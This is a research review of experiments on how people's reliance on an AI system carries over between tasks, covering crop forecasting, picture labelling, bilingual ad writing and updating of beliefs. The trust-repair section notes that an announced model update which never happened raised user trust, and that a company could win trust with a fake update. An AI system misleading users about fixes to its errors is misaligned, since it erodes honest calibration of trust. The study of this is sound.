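| Hard | Steady | 78% | 73% | −5 points | 0.22 |
| Hard | Rare | 71% | 82% | +11 points | 0.015 |

On the easy crop, choice independence failed in the same direction under both kinds of noise. People delegated the crop less often to the substitute model than to the best-possible model, although the two forecast it equally well. This moved them away from appropriate reliance, because among people who used the best-possible model, 95% under steady noise and 100% under rare noise forecast the easy crop less accurately than the model did.

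The evidence for this fall is good but not overwhelming. Erlei and colleagues relied mainly on regressions that account for each person having made ten decisions, and they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The regressions estimate falls of 7.6 percentage points under steady noise and 5.6 under rare noise, both smaller than the falls in the raw percentages. The fall under steady noise is statistically significant, but the fall under rare noise is significant only when the regression also controls for people's attitudes to risk and self-rated numeracy.

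After the paid rounds, participants rated their confidence in the model's forecasts for each crop and estimated its average error. They also rated how reliable, predictable and trustworthy the model was overall. Under steady noise, users of the substitute model were less confident in its easy-crop forecasts than users of the best-possible model were in that model's. They also believed the model had a smaller accuracy advantage over them, and they rated it lower overall. Its errors on the hard crop apparently made people think less of its easy-crop forecasts.

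Under rare noise, users of the substitute model again found it less reliable and trustworthy overall. They also delegated less than people with the best-possible model, even though the two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in their model's easy-crop forecasts or their estimates of its accuracy on those crops. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people can judge a model's accuracy on a task fairly well and still let its other failures affect whether they use it. If so, giving people accurate information about each task might not be enough to correct the problem. The evidence is indirect, however, because a non-significant difference between two groups of about 100 people does not show that they held the same beliefs, and participants gave these ratings only after making all their decisions.

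### Errors on the easy crop had mixed effects

Under steady noise, people delegated the hard crop to the best-possible model 78% of the time and to the complementary model, which made mistakes on the easy crop, 73% of the time. This difference is in the same direction as before but is not statistically significant in either the t-test or the regressions.

Under rare noise, the complementary model's mistakes on the easy crop were associated with more delegation of the hard crop (82% compared with 71%). In the regressions, the increase was 11.8 points and remained significant after adjustment for the number of tests. This increase also violates choice independence, but it brought people closer to appropriate reliance, because no participant forecast the hard crop better on average than a best-possible model.

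Erlei and colleagues had not expected this result, and it does not follow easily from what people usually assume about AI. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people predicted ChatGPT's performance on maths tasks from how difficult the tasks were for humans. This suggests that seeing an AI fail at an easy task should make people more doubtful that it can do a hard one.

Under rare noise, users of the complementary model had more confidence in its hard-crop forecasts than users of the best-possible model did, and they delegated that crop more often. Yet they rated the model as less reliable and trustworthy overall. A researcher who had collected only these overall ratings would have predicted less delegation of the hard crop.

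### Do the two effects really differ?

According to the study's abstract, people rely less on a model for the easy task when it errs on the hard one, and more on it for the hard task when it errs on the easy one. This suggests that which task the model gets wrong determines whether reliance on the other rises or falls. Erlei and colleagues tested each of the four differences against zero, but they did not test whether the effect on the easy crop differed from the effect on the hard crop. Noise can easily make the same fall significant in one comparison and non-significant in another.

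Dividing each published difference by its t-statistic gives a standard error of four to five percentage points. Combining these standard errors gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the gap between two differences.

- Under steady noise, delegation fell by 11 points on the easy crop and by 5 on the hard one. The gap of 6 points is smaller than its standard error of about 6.6, so there is no real sign that the two effects differ.
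- Under rare noise, delegation fell by 11 points on the easy crop and rose by 11 on the hard one. The gap of 22 points is about three times its standard error of 6.9, which would be unusual if the effects were the same.

This calculation treats the two differences as independent, but both use the same group of people with the best-possible model. If people who often delegate one crop also tend to delegate the other, the true standard errors are somewhat smaller. That would strengthen the result under rare noise, but the 6-point gap under steady noise would probably still not be statistically significant. The evidence for a contrast between complementary and substitute models therefore comes only from the rare-noise groups.

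The same method can test whether the noise condition mattered for the hard crop. The effect was −5 points under steady noise and +11 under rare noise. This gap of 16 points has a standard error of about 6, so it is probably not just chance. The calculation needs no adjustment for a shared group because the two effects come from four separate groups of people.

Under rare noise, people delegated the hard crop to the complementary model 11 points more often than to the best-possible model, but the complementary model accounts for only part of this difference. Delegation to the complementary model was 9 points higher than under steady noise, and delegation to the best-possible model was 7 points lower. If people had delegated the hard crop to the best-possible model 78% of the time, as they did under steady noise, the difference would have been 4 points. So the finding that an AI's mistakes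 on an easy task increase reliance on it for a hard one partly reflects unusually low delegation to the best-possible model under rare noise.

### What the carry-over cost

The payment rule makes it possible to estimate what people lost by delegating less, since each unit of error cost one coin. Under steady noise, users of the substitute model missed by 8.25 units on average on the easy crop, while the model missed by about 2.5. Each easy-crop forecast that a typical person kept therefore cost about 5.7 coins in expectation. If delegation falls by 11 percentage points, the average loss per easy-crop forecast is:

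$$0.11 \times 5.7 \approx 0.6 \text{ coins}$$

That is between four and five pence, when a perfect forecast paid £2.50.

People lost much more through their general reluctance to delegate the easy crop. Even with a model that was as good as possible at both crops, they made 54% of easy-crop forecasts themselves under steady noise. Each of these cost them 5.7 coins, for an average loss of about 3.1 coins per easy-crop forecast. The substitute model's errors on the hard crop increased this loss by about a fifth.

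Changes in delegation affected earnings more on the hard crop. Under rare noise, the complementary model's forecasts were off by 2.5 units on average and its users' own forecasts by 13.6, so delegating a forecast saved about 11 coins. An 11-point rise in delegation was worth about 1.2 coins per forecast, twice what the fall on the easy crop cost. Under steady noise, the 5-point fall on the hard crop would have cost about 0.5 coins per forecast, if it was real.

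These estimates use averages, and the people who changed their behaviour may not have been average. Individual accuracy on the easy crop varied widely. Among users of the substitute model under steady noise, average errors had a mean of 8.25 and a standard deviation of 6.5. If the people who stopped delegating were good forecasters who missed by 5 units, the 11-point fall cost less than 0.3 coins per forecast. If they missed by 15, it cost about 1.4. The amounts also depend on the experiment's payment rule. In medicine or finance, the same change in delegation could be trivial or very serious, depending on the consequences of a mistake.

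### Steady errors and rare errors

Erlei and colleagues also asked whether people react differently to constant small errors than to occasional large ones. They looked separately at noise, which no forecaster can avoid, and at the model's mistakes.

To study noise, the researchers compared the two groups that had the best-possible model, one with rare noise and one with steady noise. People delegated the easy crop slightly more often under rare noise (52% vs. 46%) and the hard crop slightly more often under steady noise (78% vs. 71%). Neither difference was significant in the basic regressions, but the difference on the hard crop became significant once the researchers controlled for numeracy and attitudes to risk.

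People's self-confidence may explain the pattern on the hard crop. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in their own hard-crop forecasts at 2.42 under rare noise and 2.08 under steady noise. Yet their forecasts were worse under rare noise, with an average error of 13.8 units compared with 12.0. Under rare noise, four rounds in five have no random error, so people can more easily feel that they have found the rule. Under steady noise, even a good rule almost never gives exactly the right answer. This mattered less on the easy crop, because the instructions gave everyone a rule.

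Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found earlier that people reject algorithms partly because they want a chance of a near-perfect forecast. The crop-forecasting experiment complicates that finding. When noise was rare, the model's forecasts were exactly right in most rounds, yet people delegated the hard crop to it no more often, and perhaps less. Noise affects how people see both the model and themselves, so reducing it can raise their confidence in either.

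The researchers measured how people responded to the model's own mistakes by how often they delegated the crop on which it erred. On the easy crop, people responded sensibly. Those who forecast it better than the complementary model delegated it 20% of the time when the model made large mistakes in half the rounds, and 10% when it made moderate mistakes in every round. The 22% of people who forecast it worse than the model delegated it about 55% of the time, close to the rate for the best-possible model.

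On the hard crop, about three quarters of people forecast better than the substitute model, and they delegated to it 25–30% of the time. But people who forecast worse than the substitute model also delegated less than people with the best-possible model did. They delegated 56% of the time compared with 78% under steady noise, and 55% compared with 71% under rare noise. Erlei and colleagues argue that people without a usable method can't tell how their accuracy compares with the model's, so they respond to its errors by delegating less, even when they would do better to delegate.

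That explanation fits the low confidence people had on the hard crop, but the comparison is imperfect because it compares the weakest quarter of forecasters in one group with everyone in another. The weakest forecasters also had less to gain from a model that missed by 17 units than from one that missed by 2.5, so some of them may have had little reason to care which forecast counted.

On the easy crop, people also seemed to tolerate occasional large mistakes better than constant moderate ones. The constant mistakes reduced delegation by about 7 points more, although both kinds added 12 units on average. On the hard crop, the difference was about 5 points and not significant. A model that makes the best possible forecast in half of all rounds may look more useful than one that is always noticeably wrong, at least to someone who knows the task well enough to see the difference.

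### Noise and model errors changed together

The increase in delegation under rare noise has an obvious problem of interpretation. The two complementary conditions differ in two ways at once.

| | Steady noise | Rare noise |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary model on the easy crop | Best possible half the time, very wrong half the time | Moderately wrong every time |
| Complementary model on the hard crop | Slightly wrong almost every time | Exactly right in 80% of rounds |

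Delegation of the hard crop may have risen because the noise allowed the model to be exactly right often, because its mistakes on the easy crop were constant, or because both together made the contrast between the crops obvious. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Erlei and colleagues first report that the effect holds only for constant, moderate mistakes by the model, but in their discussion they say that it holds only when the noise allows many perfect forecasts on the hard crop.

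To find out which description is right, a researcher would need to test the two missing combinations: a model that is moderately wrong every time under steady noise, and one that is very wrong half the time under rare noise. The comparison between occasional and constant model errors on the easy crop has the same weakness, because the noise also changed.

The fall in delegation of the easy crop is less exposed to this problem because it was about the same size under both combinations. But in both, the model's mistakes had a different pattern from the noise around them, which may have made them stand out. Erlei and colleagues caution that other kinds of error might not produce a violation of choice independence.

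The label "rare" can also mislead, because the model errors it describes happened in half of all rounds. They were this frequent because making them rarer and correspondingly larger would have upset the payment scheme. A participant would have encountered about five in the ten training rounds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to an AI system that works well for weeks and then makes one serious mistake in another task.

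### Hints, irrigation and real experts

Another limit on how far the results apply is that the participants' expertise came from a few sentences of instruction. Real experts know more about their field and probably have a better idea of what they are good at. Erlei and colleagues note that people with experience and knowledge of a field often make more consistent choices, including fewer violations of the original independence axiom, so experts might be better at keeping an AI's performance in one task from affecting their reliance on it in another. But they warn that experts may be especially likely to give up useful systems, because the harmful fall in delegation occurred in the task people knew better. The experiment included no experts, so its results don't show which effect would be stronger.

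The best-possible model was far ahead of participants even in the human expertise domain, so almost everyone who kept an easy-crop forecast for themselves did worse on average as a result. A radiologist, by contrast, may be about as good as an AI system at reading common scans, so relying on it less would do little harm. Erlei and colleagues expect that results could differ where many people outperform the AI at the familiar task.

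Both tasks involved forecasting irrigation from the same three numbers, on the same screen and in the same round. Some participants may have judged only whether the model was good at predicting irrigation and applied that judgement to both crops. That would still violate choice independence as the researchers define it, but people might find it easier to separate less similar tasks, such as grammar and travel planning. But participants clearly distinguished the crops to some extent. They delegated the hard crop to the best-possible model much more often than the easy one, and under rare noise they had more confidence in the complementary model's hard-crop forecasts despite trusting the model less overall. Showing the crops side by side could have encouraged people to form one impression of the model, or it could have made the difference between its records on the two crops easier to notice.

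The substitute model's mistakes were also large. On the hard crop, it was less accurate than an untrained person, and a company might never release a product that bad. Smaller mistakes might not affect how much people rely on a model in other tasks. Erlei and colleagues reply that companies do release systems with very weak areas, citing ChatGPT as an example. General-purpose chatbots fit this description better than specialised tools, because a company can release a chatbot that is excellent at most tasks without checking every task someone might try.

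The experiment was also unusual in that participants saw the model's errors as exact numbers for both tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap!* that this removed most of the uncertainty about how well the model performed. Users of a writing assistant have to judge its quality from a few experiences and may never learn that a particular answer was wrong. With less evidence about each task, they might rely more on their experience with one task when judging the assistant on another.

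### Later tests of the contrast

*Mind the Gap!* summarises the crop experiment as showing that errors in one task reduce trust and delegation in the other. This fits the most consistent part of the evidence but omits the increase on the hard crop, which would matter most to someone building a complementary system. If the increase is real, such a system's mistakes in the user's own area of expertise could make people more willing to use it where they need it. The increase may instead be a product of one combination of noise and errors, in which case the best estimate is a small fall or no change.

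Later experiments have not settled the matter. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, every group used an AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. The groups differed only in the order of the tasks. No group saw an AI that was good at grammar and bad at travel planning, so the experiment can't compare the effects of complementary and substitute systems.

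*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest later test. In this preregistered experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool make ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. The experiment then measured reliance by how much participants bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded.

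More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one failure to $0.21 after five. The type of diagram the tool failed on made little difference. People bid an average of $0.23 after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and $0.25 after seeing it fail on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues had predicted lower bids after failures on simple diagrams, but the difference was not significant. There was no sign that failing at easy work made people more willing to use the tool.

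This result is some evidence against a general rule that mistakes on easy tasks increase reliance, but it doesn't directly contradict the crop experiment. The average bids covered new diagrams of every difficulty, whereas reliance in the crop experiment increased only on the hard task. Participants in the diagram experiment were also judging a single kind of work, and they hadn't been given special knowledge of the simple diagrams. Anthis and colleagues leave to future research the question of how errors carry over between different kinds of task, such as diagrams, writing and mathematics.

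## Tests with image classification and two-language writing

Unlike participants in the crop-forecasting experiment, people who ask an AI system about something unfamiliar often know only how well it does on tasks they can check themselves. Two other experiments looked for carry-over in conditions closer to this. In one, people identified pictures, and in the other, they wrote advertisements with an AI assistant.

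### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) showed 300 people a series of pictures, each with a label from a simulated AI. Half saw animals and the other half saw shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as dogs, horses and circles. The unfamiliar animals included the markhor (a wild goat) and the perentie (a large lizard). The researchers invented the unfamiliar shapes and their names, such as "Pyrangle" and "Tenectus".

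In each trial, participants saw a picture, waited three seconds for the AI's label, decided whether the label was accurate and rated their confidence. They were never told whether they were right. On familiar pictures, they judged 99.7% of the labels correctly for shapes and 90% for animals. On unfamiliar pictures, they judged about 50% correctly, which is no better than chance. When they accepted a label for an unfamiliar picture, they did so mostly because of what they thought of the AI.

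Participants completed three phases of ten trials, and each phase mixed five familiar and five unfamiliar pictures. The AI was accurate in the first phase, inaccurate in the second and accurate again in the third. Pareek and colleagues report accuracies of 80%, 20% and 80%, but they also write that the AI made only one mistake in each accurate phase, which would make it 90% accurate in those phases. After each phase, participants rated their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale.

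### How the familiar pictures affected trust

Participants were more likely to accept the AI's label for an unfamiliar picture if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. For shapes, the odds of acceptance were about 1.6 times as high after a correct label as after a mistake, which would raise acceptance from 50% to about 62%. For animals, Pareek and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.56, but their regression coefficient implies about 1.78, which would raise acceptance from 50% to 64%.

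Average trust fell during the inaccurate phase from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals, about 0.7 standard deviations in each case. There was no comparison group whose AI stayed accurate, but boredom is unlikely to explain the drop, because trust partly recovered in the third phase even when nothing was done to repair it. People who trusted the AI more after the first phase still trusted it more after the second, although its accuracy had fallen equally for everyone.

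Most participants wrote that they had used the familiar pictures as a guide, and some said they went by the one just before. The data can't confirm the second claim, because the AI labelled familiar pictures mostly correctly in the accurate phases and mostly incorrectly in the inaccurate one. People may have reacted to the latest mistake or to a run of them.

This was a sensible way to judge the AI. If it mislabelled eight of the ten pictures in the second phase, it must have mislabelled at least three of the five unfamiliar ones. Mistakes on familiar animals such as dogs were therefore evidence that it would also make mistakes on unfamiliar ones such as markhors. Because the AI's accuracy changed on both kinds of picture, the experiment doesn't test choice independence. It shows that people apply the AI's record on one kind of picture to the other when they have little else to go on, but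 not that they do so when they shouldn't.

Pareek and colleagues recognise that the same habit could mislead people when an AI's accuracy differs between tasks. After seeing a complementary system mislabel dogs, users would reject its correct labels for markhors, while users who saw a substitute system get every dog right would accept its mistakes on markhors.

Even in this experiment, participants gained little from the habit. If the AI's mistakes fell evenly on familiar and unfamiliar pictures, someone who accepted every label would have been right on about 60% of the unfamiliar ones, and someone who accepted labels in the accurate phases and rejected them in the inaccurate one would have been right on about 80%. Participants were right on 50%. They may not have tried very hard, since they received $4 for taking part and the researchers mention no bonus for correct answers.

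### Apologies, denials and updates

Between the second and third phases, Pareek and colleagues tried to repair the lost trust. In each task, they randomly assigned participants to five groups of 30. One group saw no message. The other four each saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the AI's model had been updated. In the third phase, the AI was equally accurate for everyone.

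The table compares trust after the third phase with trust in the group that saw no message, in points on the seven-point scale. Every row after the first comes from subtracting one published comparison from another.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Each difference has a standard error of just under 0.2, so only the update clearly did better than no message. The update raised trust above its level after the first phase. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but neither clearly differed from no message. Pareek and colleagues conclude that denial backfired, which is plausible but goes further than these comparisons support. In their comments, some participants called the denial deceptive and the promise insincere. The update may have worked better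 because it explained the earlier mistakes and gave people a reason to expect fewer.

The announced update never happened. The researchers made the AI accurate again for every group, so nobody saw the announcement followed by more mistakes. A company might gain the same trust by announcing an update that improved nothing, at least until users noticed errors in work they could check. The comparisons also concern general trust, so they don't show whether any message repaired carry-over, which would require making people more willing to accept labels for unfamiliar pictures.

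Other research, much of it on robots, gives less reason for optimism about repairing trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood considers it of no practical use.

Two papers report conflicting findings on denial as a way to repair trust. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denial worked, as did promises and justifications.

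Trust ratings may also miss effects on behaviour. Researchers at TU Dortmund had 261 people use a conversational AI that failed and then tried to recover. Explanations and human-like repair strategies restored trust about equally well, but people who received explanations were more likely to keep using the system.

### Advertisements in English and Spanish

In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas and colleagues studied carry-over in a task with no single right answer. Bilingual writers each wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), a conservation charity, one in English and one in Spanish. Sixteen wrote the English advertisement first, and another 16 wrote the Spanish one first. Each group had equal numbers of native English and native Spanish speakers, all of whom worked in writing-related jobs such as teaching, journalism or translation. The most persuasive advertisements earned bonuses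 of up to £10. Other participants wrote in one language without AI.

The assistant ran on a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Writers could ask it to draft text, continue a sentence by a few words, or rewrite a passage in one of six persuasive styles, for example by adding statistics or a personal story. Biswas and colleagues measured reliance mainly by counting how often writers used the drafting feature. They also measured how closely each finished advertisement resembled the assistant's text, giving more weight to longer passages.

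Writers who started with English used the drafting feature 28 times for their English advertisements. Those who had already written in Spanish used it 10 times, or 64% less (p = 0.04), and fewer of them tried it at all. The English-first group's finished English advertisements were also 14.7% more similar to the assistant's text, although the researchers give no significance test for this difference.

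The evidence for the other order is mixed. Writers used the drafting feature more in Spanish if they had started with English (p = 0.017). But the similarity between the finished Spanish advertisements and the assistant's text differed by only 1% between the two groups. Biswas and colleagues therefore conclude that starting with English had either no effect or a moderately positive one. The assistant's other features were much less popular and showed no clear pattern.

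### Could order or chance explain the result?

A general effect of task order can't explain both results. Writers might use an assistant less in their second task because they are tired or because practice has made it less necessary. Either could explain the fall in English, but would also lead to a fall in Spanish, where drafting increased.

A difference between the two groups of writers could explain the result. The English-first group used the drafting feature more in both languages and wrote longer advertisements in both, averaging 243 words against the other group's 183 in English and 194 against 159 in Spanish. Perhaps it happened to include more people who like drafting with AI or who write at length.

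Let $E_1$ and $S_2$ be the English-first group's average use of the feature in its first task (English) and its second (Spanish). Let $S_1$ and $E_2$ be the Spanish-first group's average use in its first task (Spanish) and its second (English). Then:

$$(E_1 - E_2) + (S_2 - S_1) = (E_1 + S_2) - (S_1 + E_2)$$

The left side adds up the apparent carry-over in the two languages. The right side is how much more the English-first group used the feature in total. The two are equal, so the design can't separate carry-over from a difference in how keen the groups were to use it to begin with.

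Random assignment makes a large initial difference between the groups unlikely, and the p-values account for the possibility of chance differences. But the English and Spanish results aren't independent, because the same 32 people produced both. The counts are also small. Even the English-first group used the feature less than twice per person on average for its English advertisements, so a few heavy users could account for much of the gap.

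Habit could also explain the pattern. Someone who wrote the Spanish advertisement by hand may have written the English one by hand too, without concluding anything about the assistant's English. Writers could also have translated their first advertisement, since both were for the same charity. Those going from Spanish to English might have translated it themselves, while those going from English to Spanish might have asked the assistant to do it. That would produce the observed pattern even if people's opinions of the assistant hadn't changed.

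### Was the Spanish assistant worse?

The fall in English use can be a reaction to poor performance only if writers found the assistant worse in Spanish. Biswas and colleagues support this assumption with benchmarks. On a test of following instructions over several turns, the model scored 75%, 66% and 57% in English and 43%, 44% and 42% in Spanish. It was also better at recognising persuasive text in English. On a test of recognising paraphrases, it scored 51% in English and 54% in Spanish, but both scores are close to guessing on a yes-or-no question, so they are weak evidence of its ability in either language.

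The instruction-following gap is large and relevant, since writers had to instruct the drafting feature. But nobody compared the quality of the drafts the writers received. A request for a few paragraphs about wildlife is easier than many benchmark instructions, and the Spanish may have been usable. Native Spanish speakers might also notice awkward phrases that others would miss, but with eight in each group, the experiment was too small to examine this.

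Larger models had much smaller gaps between the two languages. Biswas and colleagues cite GPT-4's scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge, 85.5% in English and 84% in Spanish. Repeating the experiment with a current model might require a language with far less training text for writers to notice a difference. A bigger difference could increase carry-over, or it could make writers more aware that they need to judge the model separately in each language.

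A stronger test would have everyone write in Spanish first and randomly give half of them a deliberately poor Spanish assistant. Both groups would then use the same English assistant after the same amount of work. If the writers with the poor Spanish assistant used the English one less, the Spanish assistant's quality would be the likely cause. Asking everyone to rate the assistant's English before the second task would help separate a change of opinion from a habit.

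### Donations after reading the advertisements

To test whether the fall in use made the advertisements less persuasive, Biswas and colleagues ran a second experiment with 720 people in the United States. Each received £1.50, read a text about the WWF and decided how much to give the charity. Native speakers of English and Spanish read texts in their own language. The texts included the assisted advertisements, advertisements that people wrote alone, advertisements that Llama wrote alone and the charity's English mission statement. Each condition had 80 readers.

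Donations averaged £0.72, and 568 people gave something. Readers gave similar amounts whether the writers had started with English or Spanish. Donations also showed no overall difference between human, assisted and AI-written advertisements. The one exception was that 31% of people who read advertisements by unaided writers gave nothing, compared with 16% of those who read the mission statement (p = 0.026). With so many possible comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

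The experiment could still have missed a meaningful difference. The published comparison of men's and women's donations implies a standard deviation of about £0.54. With 80 readers in each condition, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is:

$$0.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{80} + \frac{1}{80}} \approx £0.085$$

The experiment therefore had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 17 pence, which is nearly a quarter of the average donation. Differences in quality among the 16 advertisements in each condition add to the uncertainty.

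If using the assistant less did not make the writing less persuasive, it was not a serious mistake. Unlike the better crop-forecasting models, the assistant offered no clear advantage on average. Writers who used it less may still have taken longer, but the published results don't compare how long writers took with more or less help. The extra time could matter a good deal to a translator with ten pages to finish, even if readers could not tell the difference.

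The choice of task may also have hidden a harmful effect of the fall in use. Biswas and colleagues point out that short advertisements leave little room for skill and that changing how generous people feel is difficult. The same fall in use could matter more in longer or more technical writing, but their data don't show how much more.

### What readers believed about AI authorship

Donors were poor at recognising AI writing. About 57% thought an AI had written the advertisements that people wrote unaided, compared with 54% for AI-assisted advertisements and 58% for those Llama wrote alone. A charity therefore can't avoid suspicion by having its staff write without AI.

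Those who suspected an AI were almost 50% more likely to donate nothing. Biswas and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this difference, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.016. Their average donation was also slightly lower, though not significantly (p = 0.10).

Most of the difference came from Spanish-speaking women. They gave £0.73 on average if they thought an AI had written the advertisement and £0.94 if they thought a person had. Of those who thought an AI had written it, 23% gave nothing, compared with 6% of those who thought a person had. Spanish-speaking men showed a much smaller difference in the same direction, and English speakers showed none.

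These results don't establish that suspecting an AI wrote an advertisement makes people donate less. Participants gave their opinion about authorship after deciding how much to donate. Someone who found an advertisement unconvincing might both give less and guess that an AI wrote it, and someone who had kept the money might say an AI wrote it to justify that choice. A better test would be to randomly tell readers that a person or an AI had written the same text. The effect was also concentrated in one of four groups, which is another reason to repeat the study before drawing conclusions about language or gender.

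### Later evidence

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the picture or writing experiment by December 2026. The closest follow-up is the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people's expectations of an AI's accuracy partly carried over to the next task.

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the kind of diagram the tool failed on made no significant difference to bids, but failures on simple diagrams did more to lower people's ratings of general statements about AI, such as "Using AI increases my productivity" (p = 0.036). Errors in one narrow task can apparently change what people say about AI without a matching change in what they will pay to use it. This is a reason for caution about the picture experiment's repair results, which rest on trust ratings.

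In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), twenty students used one AI agent for five tasks, and their trust in it differed significantly between tasks. Trust averaged 3.10 for drafting emails and between 3.85 and 3.95 for three low-stakes advisory tasks. The researchers conclude that people set their trust for each task rather than for the agent as a whole, which might seem to rule out carry-over.

But carry-over can occur even when trust differs between tasks. A student could trust the agent less with email than with advice and still lower both ratings after it gave bad advice. The study could not detect this, because it did not vary the agent's errors. The students also strongly preferred to approve emails themselves, probably because an email is hard to take back once sent. Their lower trust with email may have reflected the consequences of a mistake more than doubts about the agent's writing ability.

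## How beliefs about accuracy carry over, and when that is reasonable

To find out whether an opinion of an AI system carries over between tasks, researchers need to know what people expect of the system before and after each task. Biswas and colleagues collected these expectations in a preregistered experiment in which 240 US adults made 7,200 decisions with the same simulated assistant.

### Three tasks with one assistant

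Participants checked sentences for grammar mistakes, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures with the help of an assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. The researchers chose accuracy levels that were easy to tell apart and did not try to match a particular model.

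Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right, which is their prior belief. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and rated the assistant again. Their rating after the tenth round is their posterior, or final, belief about the assistant's accuracy on that task.

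People who ended one task with a higher opinion of the assistant also began the next with higher expectations. In the main statistical model, people whose final belief was 10 points higher started the next task with a belief about 3 points higher (a slope of 0.296). A simpler model that pooled everyone's answers gave a slope of 0.43.

Participants seem to have had few ideas of their own about which tasks suit an AI. Among people who finished the previous task with the same belief about the assistant's accuracy, initial estimates of its accuracy on travel and pictures were within three points of those for grammar, and the differences were not significant. Its actual accuracy differed by up to 60 points between tasks.

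### How far people moved after each answer

Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, would produce. They treated a prior belief as a number of imaginary past observations. Someone who expects 70% accuracy with a weight of eight, for example, reasons as if they had already seen eight answers and 5.6 of them had been right. After each new answer, their belief should change by:

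$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

Here $f_t$ is 1 if answer number $t$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, $m_{t-1}$ is the Bayesian belief just before that answer, and $n_0$ is the weight of the prior. If the first answer is wrong, the change is:

$$\frac{0 - 0.70}{8 + 1} \approx -0.078$$

The belief falls by 7.8 points, to about 62%. A correct answer would have raised it by 3.3 points. Later answers change the belief less because it is already based on more evidence.

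To find each person's weight, the researchers asked what that person would believe if the next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The two replies should differ by $1/(n_0 + 1)$. If someone says 73.3% and 62.2%, the difference is 11.1 points, or one ninth, so their weight is eight.

Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the formula requires. The person in the example would lower their belief by 3.9 points instead of 7.8. Over ten grammar rounds in which the assistant answered three correctly, a Bayesian's belief would fall from 70% to 48%, while the belief of someone updating at half the rate would fall only to 59%. That person would then start the next task thinking the assistant was about twice as accurate at grammar as it was.

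The estimate of one half depends on how well people can predict their own reactions. Random error in their replies about imaginary answers would tend to lower the measured rate, so the real under-reaction may be milder. Many replies were also inconsistent. The 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds that passed the strictest checks gave a rate of 0.52, while looser checks gave 0.47 to 0.49.

### From belief to delegation

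People's beliefs about the assistant's accuracy and their confidence in themselves both predicted whether they delegated. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, believing the assistant to be 10 points more accurate would raise that chance to about 55%, and 10 points more self-confidence would lower it to about 46%, with the other factor held constant in each case. Beliefs about the assistant mattered most on grammar and least on pictures.

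People also delegated more on some tasks than others when their beliefs about the assistant were the same. Someone with a 50% chance of delegating a grammar question would, with the same belief, delegate a travel question about 69% of the time and a picture question about 76%. Biswas and colleagues suggest that people may have found grammar more manageable and so saw less need for help.

Beliefs and confidence were not randomly assigned, so these figures may not show the effect of changing either one. A person who likes automation might rate the assistant highly and also enjoy handing work to it. The same problem affects the carry-over slope.

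### Did one task change expectations of the next?

Some people are optimistic about technology in general and would rate the assistant highly in every task. Their final belief about its accuracy in one task would then predict their prior for the next, even if they learned nothing from the first. Optimism did affect the ratings, as priors were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation.

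The slope stayed at about 0.3 when the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking, but they did not adjust for willingness to trust automation, the trait most likely to cause the problem. Three other analyses in the paper's appendix give more direct evidence about causation. The table shows how much the next prior rises for each 10-point increase in the predictor.

| Predictor | Comparison | Rise in next prior |
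|---|---|---|
| Final belief | Everyone pooled | 4.3 points |
| Final belief | Main model | 3.0 points |
| Final belief | Each person only with themselves | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| Assistant's actual accuracy | Main model, without final belief | 0.9 points |
| Assistant's actual accuracy | Everyone pooled, with final belief held constant | 0.2 points (not significant) |

Comparing each person only with themselves removes the effect of stable optimism, and the estimated carry-over nearly disappears too. But this comparison is probably biased downwards, because it uses only two transitions between tasks per person. Suppose someone happens to begin their second task with unusually high expectations. They update slowly, so they also finish it with a high opinion, and then begin the third task with more ordinary expectations. From the first transition to the second, the belief they finished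 one task with has risen, while the belief they started the next with has fallen, which looks like negative carry-over.

The random order of the tasks gives a cleaner test because optimists were no more likely than others to do the picture task before the travel task. Optimism therefore can't explain why people expected more after using a more accurate assistant. By this estimate, using an assistant that was right 90% of the time instead of 30% raised the accuracy people expected in the next task by about 5 points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 8).

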